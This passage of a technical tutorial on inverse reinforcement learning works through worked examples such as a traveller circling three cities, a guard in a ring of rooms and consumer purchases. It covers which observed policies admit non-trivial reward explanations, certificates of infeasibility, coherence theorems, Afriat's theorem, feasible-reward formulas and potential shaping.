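Removing the option to stay from just one city is enough to change the answer. Suppose the traveller can stay in San Jose or Berkeley but has to leave San Francisco. The first inequality no longer applies, which leaves $V(F) \ge V(B) \ge V(J)$. The reward $(1, 0, 0)$, which is 1 in San Francisco and 0 elsewhere, now explains the circle, because moving on is the fastest way back to San Francisco. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of F, J and B are about 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32, so in San Jose and Berkeley moving on is strictly better than staying.

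If moving on is the only action in every state, there are no inequalities left to satisfy. Every reward then makes the circular policy optimal, but is also trivial because there is only one policy.

### A known cost for each move

Now put the fare back. Each move costs a known amount $c > 0$, staying is free, and the reward for being in each city is still unknown. The value of San Francisco is now $V(F) = r(F) - c + \gamma V(J)$. Staying there once and then resuming the circle is worth $r(F) + \gamma V(F)$. Moving on is at least as good exactly when $\gamma(V(J) - V(F)) \ge c$, and the other two cities give the same condition:

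$$\gamma\bigl(V(J) - V(F)\bigr) \ge c, \qquad \gamma\bigl(V(B) - V(J)\bigr) \ge c, \qquad \gamma\bigl(V(F) - V(B)\bigr) \ge c.$$

Add them up. On the left every value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so what remains is

$$0 \ge 3c,$$

which is false. No state reward makes the policy optimal, not even a constant one, since a traveller who is indifferent between the cities would stay put and save the fare. The feasible set is empty in the strongest sense, because the known cost puts a positive number on the right-hand side of each inequality.

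The same sum shows that this result depends on $c$ being positive. If $c$ were zero, constant rewards would again be feasible. If $c$ were negative, moving would itself be rewarded, which would be enough to explain the circular policy.

If the traveller must leave San Francisco, the contradiction disappears even with a positive fare. Suppose a visit there is worth $R$ and a visit anywhere else is worth nothing. The tightest condition is at San Jose, which for $\gamma = 0.9$ is $0.299R \ge c$. With a fare of \$50 a leg, a visit to San Francisco must be worth at least about \$167.

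### Weights that prove an explanation does not exist

Adding the three inequalities gave a proof that anyone can check without searching through rewards. This kind of proof is called a certificate of infeasibility, which is a set of non-negative weights such that the weighted sum of the inequalities shows that no solution of the required kind exists. In the circle with fares, each inequality has weight 1.

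In general, let $A$ be the matrix with one row $P_{\pi(s)}(s,\cdot) - P_a(s,\cdot)$ for each state $s$ and rival action $a$. The observed policy is optimal when $AV \ge 0$, and each such $V$ gives one state reward. Two theorems determine which solutions exist. Each gives two alternatives, exactly one of which is true. *Inequalities and alternatives* (Border, 2020) dates the theorems to 1873 and 1915 and proves the later one in full.

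- Gordan's theorem: either some $V$ makes every entry of $AV$ positive, or there are non-negative weights $p$, not all zero, with $pA = 0$.
- Stiemke's theorem: either some $V$ makes every entry of $AV$ non-negative and at least one positive, or there are weights $p$, all strictly positive, with $pA = 0$.

The two alternatives in each theorem can't both hold. If $pA = 0$, then $p(AV) = (pA)V = 0$ for every $V$. But under the first alternative of either Gordan's or Stiemke's theorem, $p(AV)$ would be a sum of non-negative terms with at least one positive, and so would be positive.

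The harder part to prove is that one of the alternatives always holds. The two-state world shows why if we plot the entry of $AV$ for state 1 on one axis and the entry for state 2 on the other. For "always switch", with $d = V(2) - V(1)$, the possible points $(d, -d)$ form a falling line that touches the non-negative quadrant only at the origin. The direction perpendicular to this line, $(1, 1)$, gives the weights. For "always to 1", the possible points $(d, d)$ form a rising line that passes through the interior of the quadrant. The perpendicular direction is then $(1, -1)$, which can't serve as a certificate because its entries have opposite signs.

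Border's proof of Stiemke's theorem does this in any number of dimensions. The possible vectors $AV$ form a subspace. If that subspace contains no non-negative vector besides zero, a plane separates it from the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the weights, which are all positive because every corner of the set of non-negative vectors lies on the positive side.

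For policies, Gordan's theorem gives the condition for a strict solution to exist, and Stiemke's theorem gives the condition for a non-trivial one. Stiemke's theorem applies because a state reward is trivial exactly when all entries of $AV$ are zero. *Motzkin transposition theorem*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, derives both theorems from a more general one and explains geometrically that Gordan's weights may lie on the edge of the non-negative region, while Stiemke's must lie in its interior.

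A non-trivial reward can exist even when no strict solution does. Suppose "go" now leads from San Francisco to San Jose, from San Jose to San Francisco, and from Berkeley to San Francisco, and the only alternative in each city is to stay. A traveller who always goes ends up alternating between San Francisco and San Jose. The inequalities are $V(F) = V(J) \ge V(B)$. The weights $(1, 1, 0)$ satisfy Gordan's condition, so no strict solution exists, and going and staying must be equally good in San Francisco and San Jose. But no certificate can put a positive weight on Berkeley's row, so a non-trivial reward must exist. One is $(1, 1, 0)$, the reward of someone who likes San Francisco and San Jose equally and prefers both to Berkeley.

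If strictly positive weights $p$ satisfy $pA = 0$, then every feasible $V$ satisfies $AV = 0$. Constant vectors always solve this equation, and they are its only solutions exactly when $A$ has rank $n - 1$, where $n$ is the number of states. So only constant rewards make the policy optimal exactly when such weights exist and $A$ has rank $n - 1$.

Suppose the ring has four cities, the traveller must move one city clockwise or anticlockwise at each step, and we observe the clockwise policy. The four rows, each with weight 1, sum to zero, but their rank is 2 instead of 3. The lower rank makes some non-constant values feasible, such as $V = (10, 9, 10, 9)$, which come from the reward $(1.9, 0, 1.9, 0)$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. This reward is not constant, but it is still trivial because the traveller alternates between odd and even cities under every policy.

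The last two results on the list are also in Border's notes. A consequence of Farkas's theorem of 1902 applies to inequalities $AV \ge b$ where $b$ is known, as in the circle with fares. A theorem that Border credits to Morris applies to the policies for which Ng and Russell's original program, without the penalty, has an optimum of zero.

| What does not exist | Weights $p$ with $pA = 0$ that prove it |
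|---|---|
| A strict solution | Non-negative, not all zero (Gordan) |
| A solution with a uniquely best observed action in some state | Non-negative, with a positive weight in every state (Morris) |
| A non-trivial solution | All positive (Stiemke) |
| A non-constant solution | All positive, and $A$ has rank $n - 1$ |
| Any solution to $AV \ge b$ | Non-negative, with $p \cdot b > 0$ (Farkas) |

A linear programming solver can find these weights. The repaired program from the previous section maximizes the sum of all the gaps, and the solver also returns a non-negative multiplier for each inequality. If the optimum is zero, then by linear programming duality, adding 1 to each multiplier gives a set of Stiemke's weights. When the transition probabilities are rational, whole-number weights also exist, so the final check can be done without rounding.

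### What the weights mean

We can scale the weights to sum to 1 and treat them as probabilities. Suppose we draw a state and a rival action with these probabilities. The equation $pA = 0$ means that, averaged over the draws, the next state has the same distribution whether the agent takes the observed action or the rival.

A state reward depends only on which city the traveller is in, not on whether the traveller moves on or stays. If the current city is equally likely to be any of the three, then so is the next one, whichever action the traveller takes. The average value of the next city is therefore the same for both actions. So if moving on leads to something better than staying does in one city, it must lead to something worse in another, and there the traveller should have stayed.

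Unreliable transport changes the weights but not the verdict. Suppose one trip in five from San Francisco ends up in Berkeley instead of San Jose. The rows for F, J and B, with the columns in the same order, are

$$(-1,\ 0.8,\ 0.2), \qquad (0,\ -1,\ 1), \qquad (1,\ 0,\ -1),$$

and the weights 5, 4 and 5 make them sum to zero. The rank is still 2, so only constants remain. These weights are also the long-run proportions of time that the traveller spends in each city. That is no accident. When staying is the rival, $pA = 0$ means that moving on leaves the distribution $p$ unchanged, which is the definition of a stationary distribution.

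When all moves are certain, each row is an arrow from the rival's destination to the observed one, and the question becomes one about loops in a graph. (Gordan's and Stiemke's theorems have a history of such uses: Saunders and Schneider (1979), in *Applications of the Gordan-Stiemke Theorem in Combinatorial Matrix Theory*, applied them to patterns of matrix entries.)

### How many policies admit only constants

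In the two-state world, half the policies can be explained only by a reward that makes the agent indifferent between its actions. This proportion is misleading as a guide to larger worlds, at least when there are two actions per state.

The reason is a classical formula for the number of regions into which planes through the origin divide a space. According to *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (Cover and Efron, 1967), Steiner proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and Schläfli extended it to any number of dimensions. Cover used it in 1965 to count the ways of separating points into two classes. This earlier work did not concern policies, but applying the formula to them takes only a few lines.

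The two actions are $a$ and $b$, and for each state $s$ we define $d_s = P_a(s,\cdot) - P_b(s,\cdot)$. The row of the matrix $A$ for state $s$ is $d_s$ if the policy takes $a$ there and $-d_s$ if it takes $b$. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing a sign for each of the $n$ vectors $d_s$. The entries of each vector sum to zero, so all $n$ vectors lie in a space of $n - 1$ dimensions.

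Assume that the vectors are in general position, which means that any $n - 1$ of them are linearly independent. Since there is one vector too many for the space, some combination of them is zero:

$$\lambda_1 d_1 + \lambda_2 d_2 + \dots + \lambda_n d_n = 0.$$

General position makes this combination unique up to a common factor, with all coefficients nonzero. A certificate requires positive weights on the signed vectors, which is possible only if the policy's signs agree with the signs of the $\lambda_s$ in every state or disagree in every state. So exactly 2 of the $2^n$ policies admit only constant rewards, and these two take opposite actions in every state. For every other policy, Gordan's theorem gives a strict solution.

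The classical formula agrees. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one vector at a time. Each new vector brings a new plane, which splits some of the existing regions in two, and the number it splits equals the number of regions that the old planes mark out on the new one. For $n$ vectors in $n - 1$ dimensions the total comes to

$$2\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\binom{n-1}{i} = 2\bigl(2^{n-1} - 1\bigr) = 2^n - 2.$$

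Each region consists of the value functions that make one policy strictly optimal, so $2^n - 2$ policies have a strict solution and the other two do not. With three states, the regions are the six wedges formed by three lines through a point, and there are eight policies. In the three-city world, the two policies with no strict solution are "always move on" and "always stay". With 10 states, 2 of the 1,024 policies have no strict solution, and with 25 states, 2 of more than 33 million.

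Unexplainable policies of this kind are rare, but they remain unexplainable when the transition probabilities change slightly, because a small change shifts the coefficients $\lambda_s$ only slightly and does not change their signs. This is why the unreliable trip from San Francisco made no difference.

The rarity of policies that admit only constant rewards depends on having only two actions per state. With two states and three actions, the values matter only through which state is worth more. In either case, one action in each state is most likely to lead to the better state, so at most 2 of the 9 policies have a strict solution. With three states, only the direction of the value differences matters, and the possible directions form a circle. Over one full turn, the best of the three actions changes three times in each state. These nine changes divide the circle into nine arcs, each with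 its own optimal policy. The other 18 of the 27 policies admit only constants if the rows are in general position. So in a small world with many actions per state, a far larger share of policies has no strict solution than in a world with two actions per state.

### The same question with the reward fixed

So far we have assumed that the environment is known and the reward is unknown. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) instead fix any non-constant reward on states and draw the transition probabilities uniformly at random. They ask how much an agent must implicitly know about its environment to act optimally in it. They prove that each of the $m^n$ deterministic policies, with $m$ actions and $n$ states, is the unique optimal policy in an equal share of the environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore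 gives exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment, which is 2 bits for two states and two actions, and 50 bits for 25 states and four actions.

The proof of equal shares works by relabelling actions. Given two policies, it swaps the effects of their chosen actions in every state where they differ. The second policy then behaves in the new environment as the first did in the old one. The swap only reorders the coordinates that describe the environment, so it preserves volume, and the two policies are optimal on sets of environments with equal volume.

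Ties between policies do not affect this result. The difference between two policies' values is a smooth function of the transition probabilities (a ratio of polynomials, in the discounted case) and is not zero everywhere, so ties occur only on a set of volume zero. Harwood and colleagues measure optimality from a starting distribution rather than in every state, but the result still holds because in almost every environment all transitions have positive probability, so the agent visits every state.

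The two-state case shows how equal shares for all policies are consistent with a count that singles out two of them. Whether a reward makes the policy "always $a$" optimal depends on which action is more likely to lead to state 1 from each state. If $r(1) > r(2)$, state 1 is worth more under every policy, so "always $a$" is uniquely optimal when $a$ is more likely to lead there from both states. With independent uniform draws, this happens in a quarter of the environments. If $r(2) > r(1)$, the policy is optimal when $a$ is less likely to lead to state 1 from both states, which happens in another quarter. In the remaining half, $a$ is more likely to lead to state 1 from one state and less likely from the other, and only constant rewards make the policy optimal.

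In every environment, two of the four policies cannot be explained by a non-constant reward, and each policy is unexplained in this sense in half of the environments. For $n$ states and two actions, the same relabelling gives a share of $2/2^n$. Whether a policy can be explained depends on what its actions do, not on the actions' names alone. If the names "stay" and "switch" were swapped in state 2, "always switch" would describe an agent that always ends up in state 2, and $r = (0, 1)$ would explain it.

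Drawing environments uniformly is a strong assumption, and it gives zero weight to worlds like the three cities. Any environment with an impossible transition, including every deterministic one, lies on the boundary of the space, which has volume zero. The general count can be too high or too low for these environments. In the commuter's world, all eight policies have a non-trivial explanation, because Berkeley's row can never be part of a certificate. On the four-city ring, four of the sixteen policies have only trivial explanations.

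## Rewards paid only in the final state

So far the agent has collected a reward at every step, with no end in sight. Now give it a deadline. It moves for $T$ steps, and nothing counts except the state it ends in. Moves are certain, the agent always sees which state it is in, and its policy may depend on the time as well as the state. Some policies for such an agent are optimal only if all final states are worth the same, as johnswentworth proved in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. ("Coherence" means that an agent's choices fit together as the pursuit of one goal.)

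A simple example is an agent that never moves, although it could reach any other state in one step. On its last step, an agent in state $s$ stays there, so the reward for ending in $s$ must be at least as large as the reward for ending in any other state. This is true of every $s$, so the reward is the same for every final state.

### From choices to final states

Let $u(s)$ be the value of ending in state $s$. The best result available from any earlier state follows by working backward from the deadline:

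$$V_T(s) = u(s), \qquad V_t(s) = \max_{s'} V_{t+1}(s'),$$

where the maximum runs over the states $s'$ that the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. An earlier post by the same author, *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, illustrates this with a number game. The player has ten turns to change a whole number between 0 and 99, using four operations such as adding 2 or subtracting 1, and only the last number scores. If the score is the number itself, then 97 with one turn left is worth 99, because adding 2 is the best move. A policy is optimal exactly when it always moves to a state with the highest value within reach.

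Suppose two states both offer a choice between moving to A and moving to B, arriving at time $t$, and the policy picks A from one and B from the other. For the policy to be optimal, the first choice requires $V_t(A) \ge V_t(B)$ and the second requires the reverse, so the two values must be equal. If the policy is optimal, $V_t(A)$ is the reward of the final state it reaches from A, and $V_t(B)$ is the reward of the final state it reaches from B, so those two final states must have the same reward. Equality is transitive, so if these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same reward.

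A two-day hike is a case where the chains do not go that far. Hikers start at trailhead P or Q and can walk from either to hut A or hut B. On the second day they can climb peak X or Y from hut A, and peak Y or Z from hut B. The observed hiker walks from P to A and from Q to B, then climbs X from A and Z from B. The hut choices require $u(X) = u(Z)$, and the peak choices require $u(X) \ge u(Y)$ and $u(Z) \ge u(Y)$. The values $(1, 0, 1)$ for X, Y and Z explain these choices, though not strictly, because the two huts have equal value.

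The converse also holds. If the chains do not link all the final states, some unequal values make the policy optimal. To prove this, we translate every choice into a comparison of final states, as above, and group the final states that must be equal into classes. The remaining comparisons run between classes and never form a cycle, because a cycle would have forced its members into one class. We can therefore sort the classes so that each is above all those it must beat. We give the lowest class the value 0, the next one 1, and so on. Every comparison then holds, and since there are at least two classes, the values are not all the same. In the hike example, Y gets the value 0, and X and Z, which form one class, get the value 1.

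The post's definition of an inconsistent preference needs widening. It covers only cases where the policy makes opposite choices between the same two options. Suppose the traveller who circles through three cities, and could stay put in each, has one step left. As before, the choices imply that all three cities are worth the same. But no two cities offer the same pair of options, so the policy never makes opposite choices. The proof of the converse also counts any cycle as an inconsistency, and the theorem is correct under that wider definition.

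The post adds that the result still holds approximately when the policy makes small mistakes. If the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best result from every state, opposite choices between A and B mean that the final states they lead to differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. The two ends of a chain of ten such links can differ by up to $10\varepsilon$, so the conclusion weakens as the chains get longer.

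### A graph test for discounted rewards

The same reasoning applies to the discounted state rewards of the earlier sections, provided that moves are certain. Each inequality then compares the values of just two states, the one the policy moves to and the one a rival action leads to. Draw an arrow from each chosen next state to each available alternative. Value can't rise along an arrow, so it must be constant around a cycle. This gives three tests:

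- A strict solution exists exactly when the graph has no cycle. (Two actions with the same destination give an arrow from that state to itself, which counts as a cycle.)
- A non-trivial solution exists exactly when some arrow belongs to no cycle.
- A non-constant solution exists exactly when the graph is not strongly connected, which means that the arrows do not lead from every state to every other.

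When a solution exists, it can be found by sorting, without a linear program. The sort ranks the states, or the groups of states that cycles tie together, so that every arrow between groups points from a higher rank to a lower one. The ranks serve as $V$, and the reward is then $r(s) = V(s) - \gamma V(\text{next state})$.

Suppose a guard works in five rooms arranged in a ring and must move to a neighbouring room at each step. He walks clockwise, except in room 4, where he turns back to room 3.

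| Room | Next room | Alternative | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 → 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 → 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 → 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 → 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 → 4 |

The arrows run 3 → 1 → 4 → 2 → 5, with another from 3 to 5, so they form no cycle. Ranking the rooms in that order gives rooms 1 to 5 the values 3, 1, 4, 2 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is $(2.1, -2.6, 2.2, -1.6, -2.7)$, which makes the policy strictly optimal.

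If the guard also continues clockwise from room 4, the arrow from 3 to 5 reverses and the graph becomes the single cycle 3 → 1 → 4 → 2 → 5 → 3, so only constant rewards remain. On the ring of four cities, the clockwise policy gave two separate cycles, one through the odd cities and one through the even ones. That graph is not strongly connected, so non-constant rewards exist, but they are all trivial because every arrow belongs to a cycle.

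When moves are random, the inequalities compare averages over several states, so a graph can no longer represent them. The certificates of infeasibility from the previous section still apply.

### Consumers, budgets and Afriat's theorem

Economists were testing consumers' choices for cycles long before inverse reinforcement learning. An observer records the prices a consumer faced on several occasions and the bundle of goods the consumer bought each time, then tests whether one utility function can explain all the purchases. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, face the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, because a constant utility explains every purchase. Economists usually rule this out by assuming that more is better. If the consumer bought one bundle when another cost no more, the purchased bundle must be at least as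 good. If the other was strictly cheaper, the purchased bundle must be better, because the consumer could have bought the cheaper one and spent the change on more goods.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. Afriat's theorem of 1967 says that a strictly increasing utility explains the purchases exactly when they satisfy GARP. The theorem also turns the question into linear inequalities. Let $x_t$ be the bundle bought on occasion $t$ and $p_t$ the prices. The purchases pass exactly when there are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ with

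$$U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t) \quad \text{for all occasions } s \text{ and } t.$$

Here $U_t$ is the utility of the bundle and $\lambda_t$ can be read as the value of an extra dollar.

Suppose apples cost \$1 and pears \$2, and a consumer buys one apple and two pears for \$5. Later apples cost \$2 and pears \$1, and the consumer buys two apples and one pear, again for \$5. Each time the other bundle would have cost only \$4. The inequalities are

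$$U_2 \le U_1 - \lambda_1, \qquad U_1 \le U_2 - \lambda_2,$$

and adding them gives $0 \le -(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is false. The traveller who paid a fare for every leg of the circle led to the same kind of contradiction.

Without fares, state rewards have nothing that corresponds to the unspent dollar, so a cycle among states produces ties instead of a contradiction, and the constant rewards remain feasible. The closer counterpart to a graph without cycles is the strong axiom of revealed preference, which forbids all cycles among different bundles. Dziewulski and colleagues report that the purchases satisfy this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility explains them and has a single best bundle in every budget.

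*New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) also states a weak axiom, which applies only to pairs of purchases. It resembles the post's opposite choices between A and B, and it does not rule out longer cycles either.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, compares the two sets of inequalities and argues that revealed preference is the more general method, partly because it first checks whether the behaviour is consistent with maximizing anything. But that check has content only because the theorem excludes constant utilities, and inverse reinforcement learning gains the same check once it excludes constant or trivial rewards. A more important difference is that a consumer's utility attaches directly to the bundle, and the purchase has no later consequences in the model, whereas the comparisons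 in a decision process concern $V$, which includes everything that happens afterwards. The reward still has to be worked out from $V$.

Both problems are easy for a computer. For $N$ purchases, Krishnamurthy gives a linear program with $2N$ unknowns and a test for GARP that takes on the order of $N^3$ steps. The program replaces $\lambda_t > 0$ with $\lambda_t \ge 1$, which doesn't change whether a solution exists, because any solution can be scaled up.

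### Whether distance in time is what matters

The post states two limits on its theorem. First, the proof fails when the agent can't see the whole state. Suppose the hikers don't know the weather and only trailhead P has a forecast. Hikers from P and Q then know different things when they choose a hut, so opposite choices no longer show that the huts are equally good.

The second limit is that the theorem allows no rewards before the final state. If earlier rewards can be anything, every policy is optimal for some non-trivial reward, because the immediate reward for whatever the agent does can be made large enough to outweigh all later ones. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concludes that coherence restricts behaviour mainly when an agent is steering something far away in time. It compares this with electric fields, where charges can be arranged to produce any field, but only certain fields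 are possible in the empty space away from the charges. In the comments, the author adds that the theorem can accommodate some earlier rewards, provided there is plenty of "empty space" in which the agent receives no reward.

The argument about earlier rewards works only if they may depend on the action. Suppose instead that they depend only on the state and the time. On the hike, this loosens the constraints. The huts must still be equally valuable, but a reward of 1 for a night in hut B makes up for a peak Z that is worth 1 less than X. For the agent that never moves, every explanation is still trivial. At every time after the start, all states must have equal value, so they must all have the same reward at that time. Only the rewards at the start can differ, and the agent doesn't choose where it starts.

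In a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, its author does let short-term utility depend on the action as well as the time and the state, and argues that some such utility reproduces any table of values. Once a sign error in the formula is corrected, this utility gives the agent a reward for each move equal to the value it loses by moving. All actions are then equally good, so the utility reproduces the table but does not explain why the agent prefers any action to another.

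Coherence does not need a distant goal either. The argument about the agent that never moves uses only the agent's last step, so it works with a deadline one step away. Only constant rewards explain the discounted traveller's circle through the three cities, for every $\gamma$. This holds even at $\gamma = 0.01$, where a reward two steps away counts for one ten-thousandth of its undiscounted value.

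A distant deadline isn't sufficient either. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* notes that the theorem places no restriction on an agent that always starts in the same place if paths never meet again after they split. Any path is then the only way to its final state, so a reward for reaching that state explains it. The same holds for whole policies. If the reward for each final state is minus the number of times the path to it departs from the policy, each departure lowers the reward by exactly 1, so the policy is strictly optimal everywhere, however far off the deadline is.

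A state that records its own history has the same effect. In another commenter's example, an agent takes prize room A when it enters by the front door and prize room B when it enters by the side door. If the reward depends only on the room, the two rooms must be equally good. But the agent may prefer histories in which it walked straight ahead, if the final state also records the route.

The commenter who raised the point about paths also considers whether physics makes every state a record of its history. If so, a preference never to lie could in principle be restated as a very complicated preference about the speeds of air molecules in 2050. The commenter sets this aside as a technicality because, as far as anyone can measure, many routes lead to the same outcome. That seems right, and it suggests a better criterion than distance. A class of rewards restricts behaviour when different routes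 can lead to the same outcome and every reward in the class must give those routes the same value.

A longer delay can still tighten the restrictions, because the choice at each step is then a comparison among the same few final states. Suppose the guard who turns back in room 4 has a deadline and is rewarded only for the room he ends in. With one step left, the arrows are the ones in the table, and a strict explanation exists. With two steps left, a guard in room 5 moves to room 1 and ends in room 2, when he could have gone to room 4 and ended in room 3. This requires $u(2) \ge u(3)$. The one-step comparisons already require $u(3) \ge u(1) \ge u(4) \ge u(2)$, so rooms 1 to 4 must all have the same reward. The only non-trivial explanation left is that the guard doesn't want to end in room 5.

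## Rewards on actions: any fixed policy can be explained

A state reward restricts behaviour because it can't distinguish between two ways of reaching the same place. An action reward can, since it pays for the move as well as the place. For any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, this removes the restriction altogether. Pay the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy $\pi$ does, and nothing otherwise:

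$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Under this indicator reward, an agent that follows $\pi$ receives 1 at every step, so every state has value $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the agent departs from $\pi$ once and then returns to it, it receives nothing now and $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ afterwards, which is 1 less. Every alternative action in every state therefore has an advantage of $-1$, so $\pi$ is strictly optimal. Because all states have the same value, it doesn't matter where a departure leads, and the result holds for any transition probabilities and any discount factor.

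Rewards on actions can explain why the traveller circles through San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. Moving on has a reward of 1 and staying has a reward of 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each city has a value of 10, while staying for one step before resuming the circle has a value of 9.

With state rewards, the three inequalities for the circle added up to $0 \ge 0$, which forced all three cities to have the same value. The inequality for San Francisco now has an extra term:

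$$r(F,\text{go}) - r(F,\text{stay}) + \gamma\bigl(V(J) - V(F)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

When we add the three inequalities, the values still cancel, but the differences in immediate reward remain. The total reward for moving on, over the three cities, therefore only has to be at least the total reward for staying. A liking for travel can explain the policy, even with a fare, provided the traveller enjoys each leg by more than it costs. Similarly, a dislike of moving can explain why the two-state agent always stays put.

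The policy must be fixed. If the observer sees two different actions in one state, both must be optimal there, and the indicator reward is no longer enough to explain the behavior.

### A formula for every feasible reward

The indicator reward is only one member of the feasible set. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, gave a formula that produces all of them. To derive it, let $L(s,a) = V(s) - Q(s,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ once instead of following the policy. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, so the policy is optimal exactly when no loss is negative. For the actions the policy plays, the loss must be zero. The action value consists of the immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows,

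$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')V(s'),$$

and replacing $Q(s,a)$ by $V(s) - L(s,a)$ gives

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_a(s,s')V(s') - L(s,a), \qquad L(s,a) \ge 0,$$

with $L(s,a) = 0$ for every action the policy plays in $s$.

So every feasible reward has this form. Conversely, any numbers $V(s)$ and any losses that satisfy the two conditions give a feasible reward $r$ through the formula. For the actions the policy plays, the formula is the recursion that defines the policy's value function. That recursion has only one solution, so $V$ is the value function, $L$ is the loss, and the policy is optimal. If the policy plays one action per state and the losses of all other actions are positive, it is strictly optimal. The indicator reward comes from setting every $V(s)$ to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and every loss for an unplayed action to 1.

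In a less obvious example for the circling traveller, again with $\gamma = 0.9$, San Francisco is worth 10 and the other two cities are worth nothing.

| City | Reward for going | Reward for staying, loss 2 | Reward for staying, loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| San Jose | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Berkeley | −9 | −2 | 0 |

With a loss of 2, circling is strictly optimal, even though the immediate reward is −9 for leaving Berkeley and only −2 for staying. A traveller who leaves reaches San Francisco, whose discounted value of 9 exactly offsets the −9, for a total of 0. A traveller who stays for one step before leaving gets a total of −2.

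Metelli and colleagues point out that the policy and the environment enter the formula separately. The policy affects only the loss term, where it determines which losses must be zero. The transition probabilities and the discount factor affect only the other two terms, $V(s)$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Someone building a feasible reward can therefore independently choose the state values and the losses for actions the policy never takes.

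With $n$ states, $k$ actions and one observed action per state, we can choose $n$ values of either sign and $n(k-1)$ non-negative losses. This gives $nk$ numbers, as many as the reward has entries, and different choices always give different rewards because the reward determines $V$ and then $L$. In the 5-by-5 grid with four actions, the reward's 100 entries correspond to 25 values and 75 losses. Because we can set the loss in each inequality independently, the feasible set is always a cone with the full dimension of the reward space.

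With state rewards, however, $r(s,a)$ must be the same for all actions in a state, so the formula gives $L(s,a) = \gamma g(s,a)$, where $g(s,a)$ is the gap from the first linear program. The values then determine all the losses, so conflicts like the one in the three cities example can occur.

### The same formula with a deadline, and a misprinted sign

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi carry the formula over to problems with $H$ steps and no discounting in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The policy, the reward and the values may all depend on the step $h$. Their published formula has a plus sign before the value of the next stage. The sign should be a minus:

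$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - L_h(s,a), \qquad V_{H+1} = 0.$$

This follows from $Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)V_{h+1}(s')$ as before. The sign error is visible in the paper's appendix, where the first line of the proof has a minus and the second has a plus. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) restate the result with the minus sign in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and add the condition that the value function is zero after the last step.

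The wrong sign changes which rewards count as feasible. Suppose the two-state agent has two steps, $V_1 = 0$ in both states, $V_2 = (1, 0)$, and all losses are zero. Zero losses should make every policy optimal. With the minus sign they do, because an agent that moves into state 1 receives $-1$ on the first step and $+1$ for being there on the second, which total 0. With the plus sign, that agent receives $+1$ on both steps, for a total of 2, while an agent that goes to state 2 receives 0. The formula would therefore count a reward as feasible even though the observed policy may be the worst available under it.

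(A companion lemma in the same paper has a smaller slip. It requires zero advantage for every action whose probability is "$\ge 0$", which would include all actions. It should be "$> 0$".)

The indicator reward also works here if it rewards the action observed in that state at that step. It may fail if the reward can't depend on time but the policy does. Suppose an agent in a one-state environment presses a red button on the first step and a green one on the second. A reward function that is the same on both steps can explain this policy only if it assigns the same reward to both buttons.

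### Indifference in disguise

In the last column of the traveller's table, all losses are zero. The rewards range from $-9$ to 10, and they look like the tastes of someone with strong feelings about San Francisco, yet every policy is optimal under them. Staying in San Francisco forever earns 1 per step, which is worth 10. Circling earns 10 now, costs 9 two steps later, and repeats every three steps, which is worth

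$$\frac{10 - 0.81 \times 9}{1 - 0.729} = 10$$

as well.

Rewards of this kind come from applying potential shaping to the zero reward. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced shaping in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), where they asked which changes to a reward preserve the optimal policy. Shaping preserves it because the added terms cancel along any path. Each step adds the value of the current state and subtracts the discounted value of the next, which the following step adds back. Only the value of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that.

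For action rewards, excluding constants is therefore much too weak a test. The shaped zero rewards form a subspace with one dimension for each state, and the constants, which come from giving every state the same $V$, account for only one of these dimensions. In the 5-by-5 grid, excluding constants would leave 24 of the 25 dimensions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* warns that a linear program with only the feasibility constraints may return a degenerate reward, depending on how the solver breaks ties. A constant reward is easy to recognize in the output, but a shaped one looks like a meaningful result until someone computes the losses.

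Excluding all trivial rewards, not just constant ones, gives a correct test, but every fixed policy passes it as long as some state has a second action. We can make that action's loss positive, which makes the reward non-trivial.

At the other extreme is an agent that plays every action in every state. All the losses must then be zero, so only shaped zero rewards remain. This is the fate of a traveller who tosses a coin in each city to decide whether to move on. A biased coin doesn't help, because the formula takes no notice of an action's probability unless it is zero. A policy that moves on 99% of the time has the same feasible set as one that moves on half the time. (Models in which the agent chooses better actions more often do use the probabilities, but they replace the assumption that the agent is optimal.)

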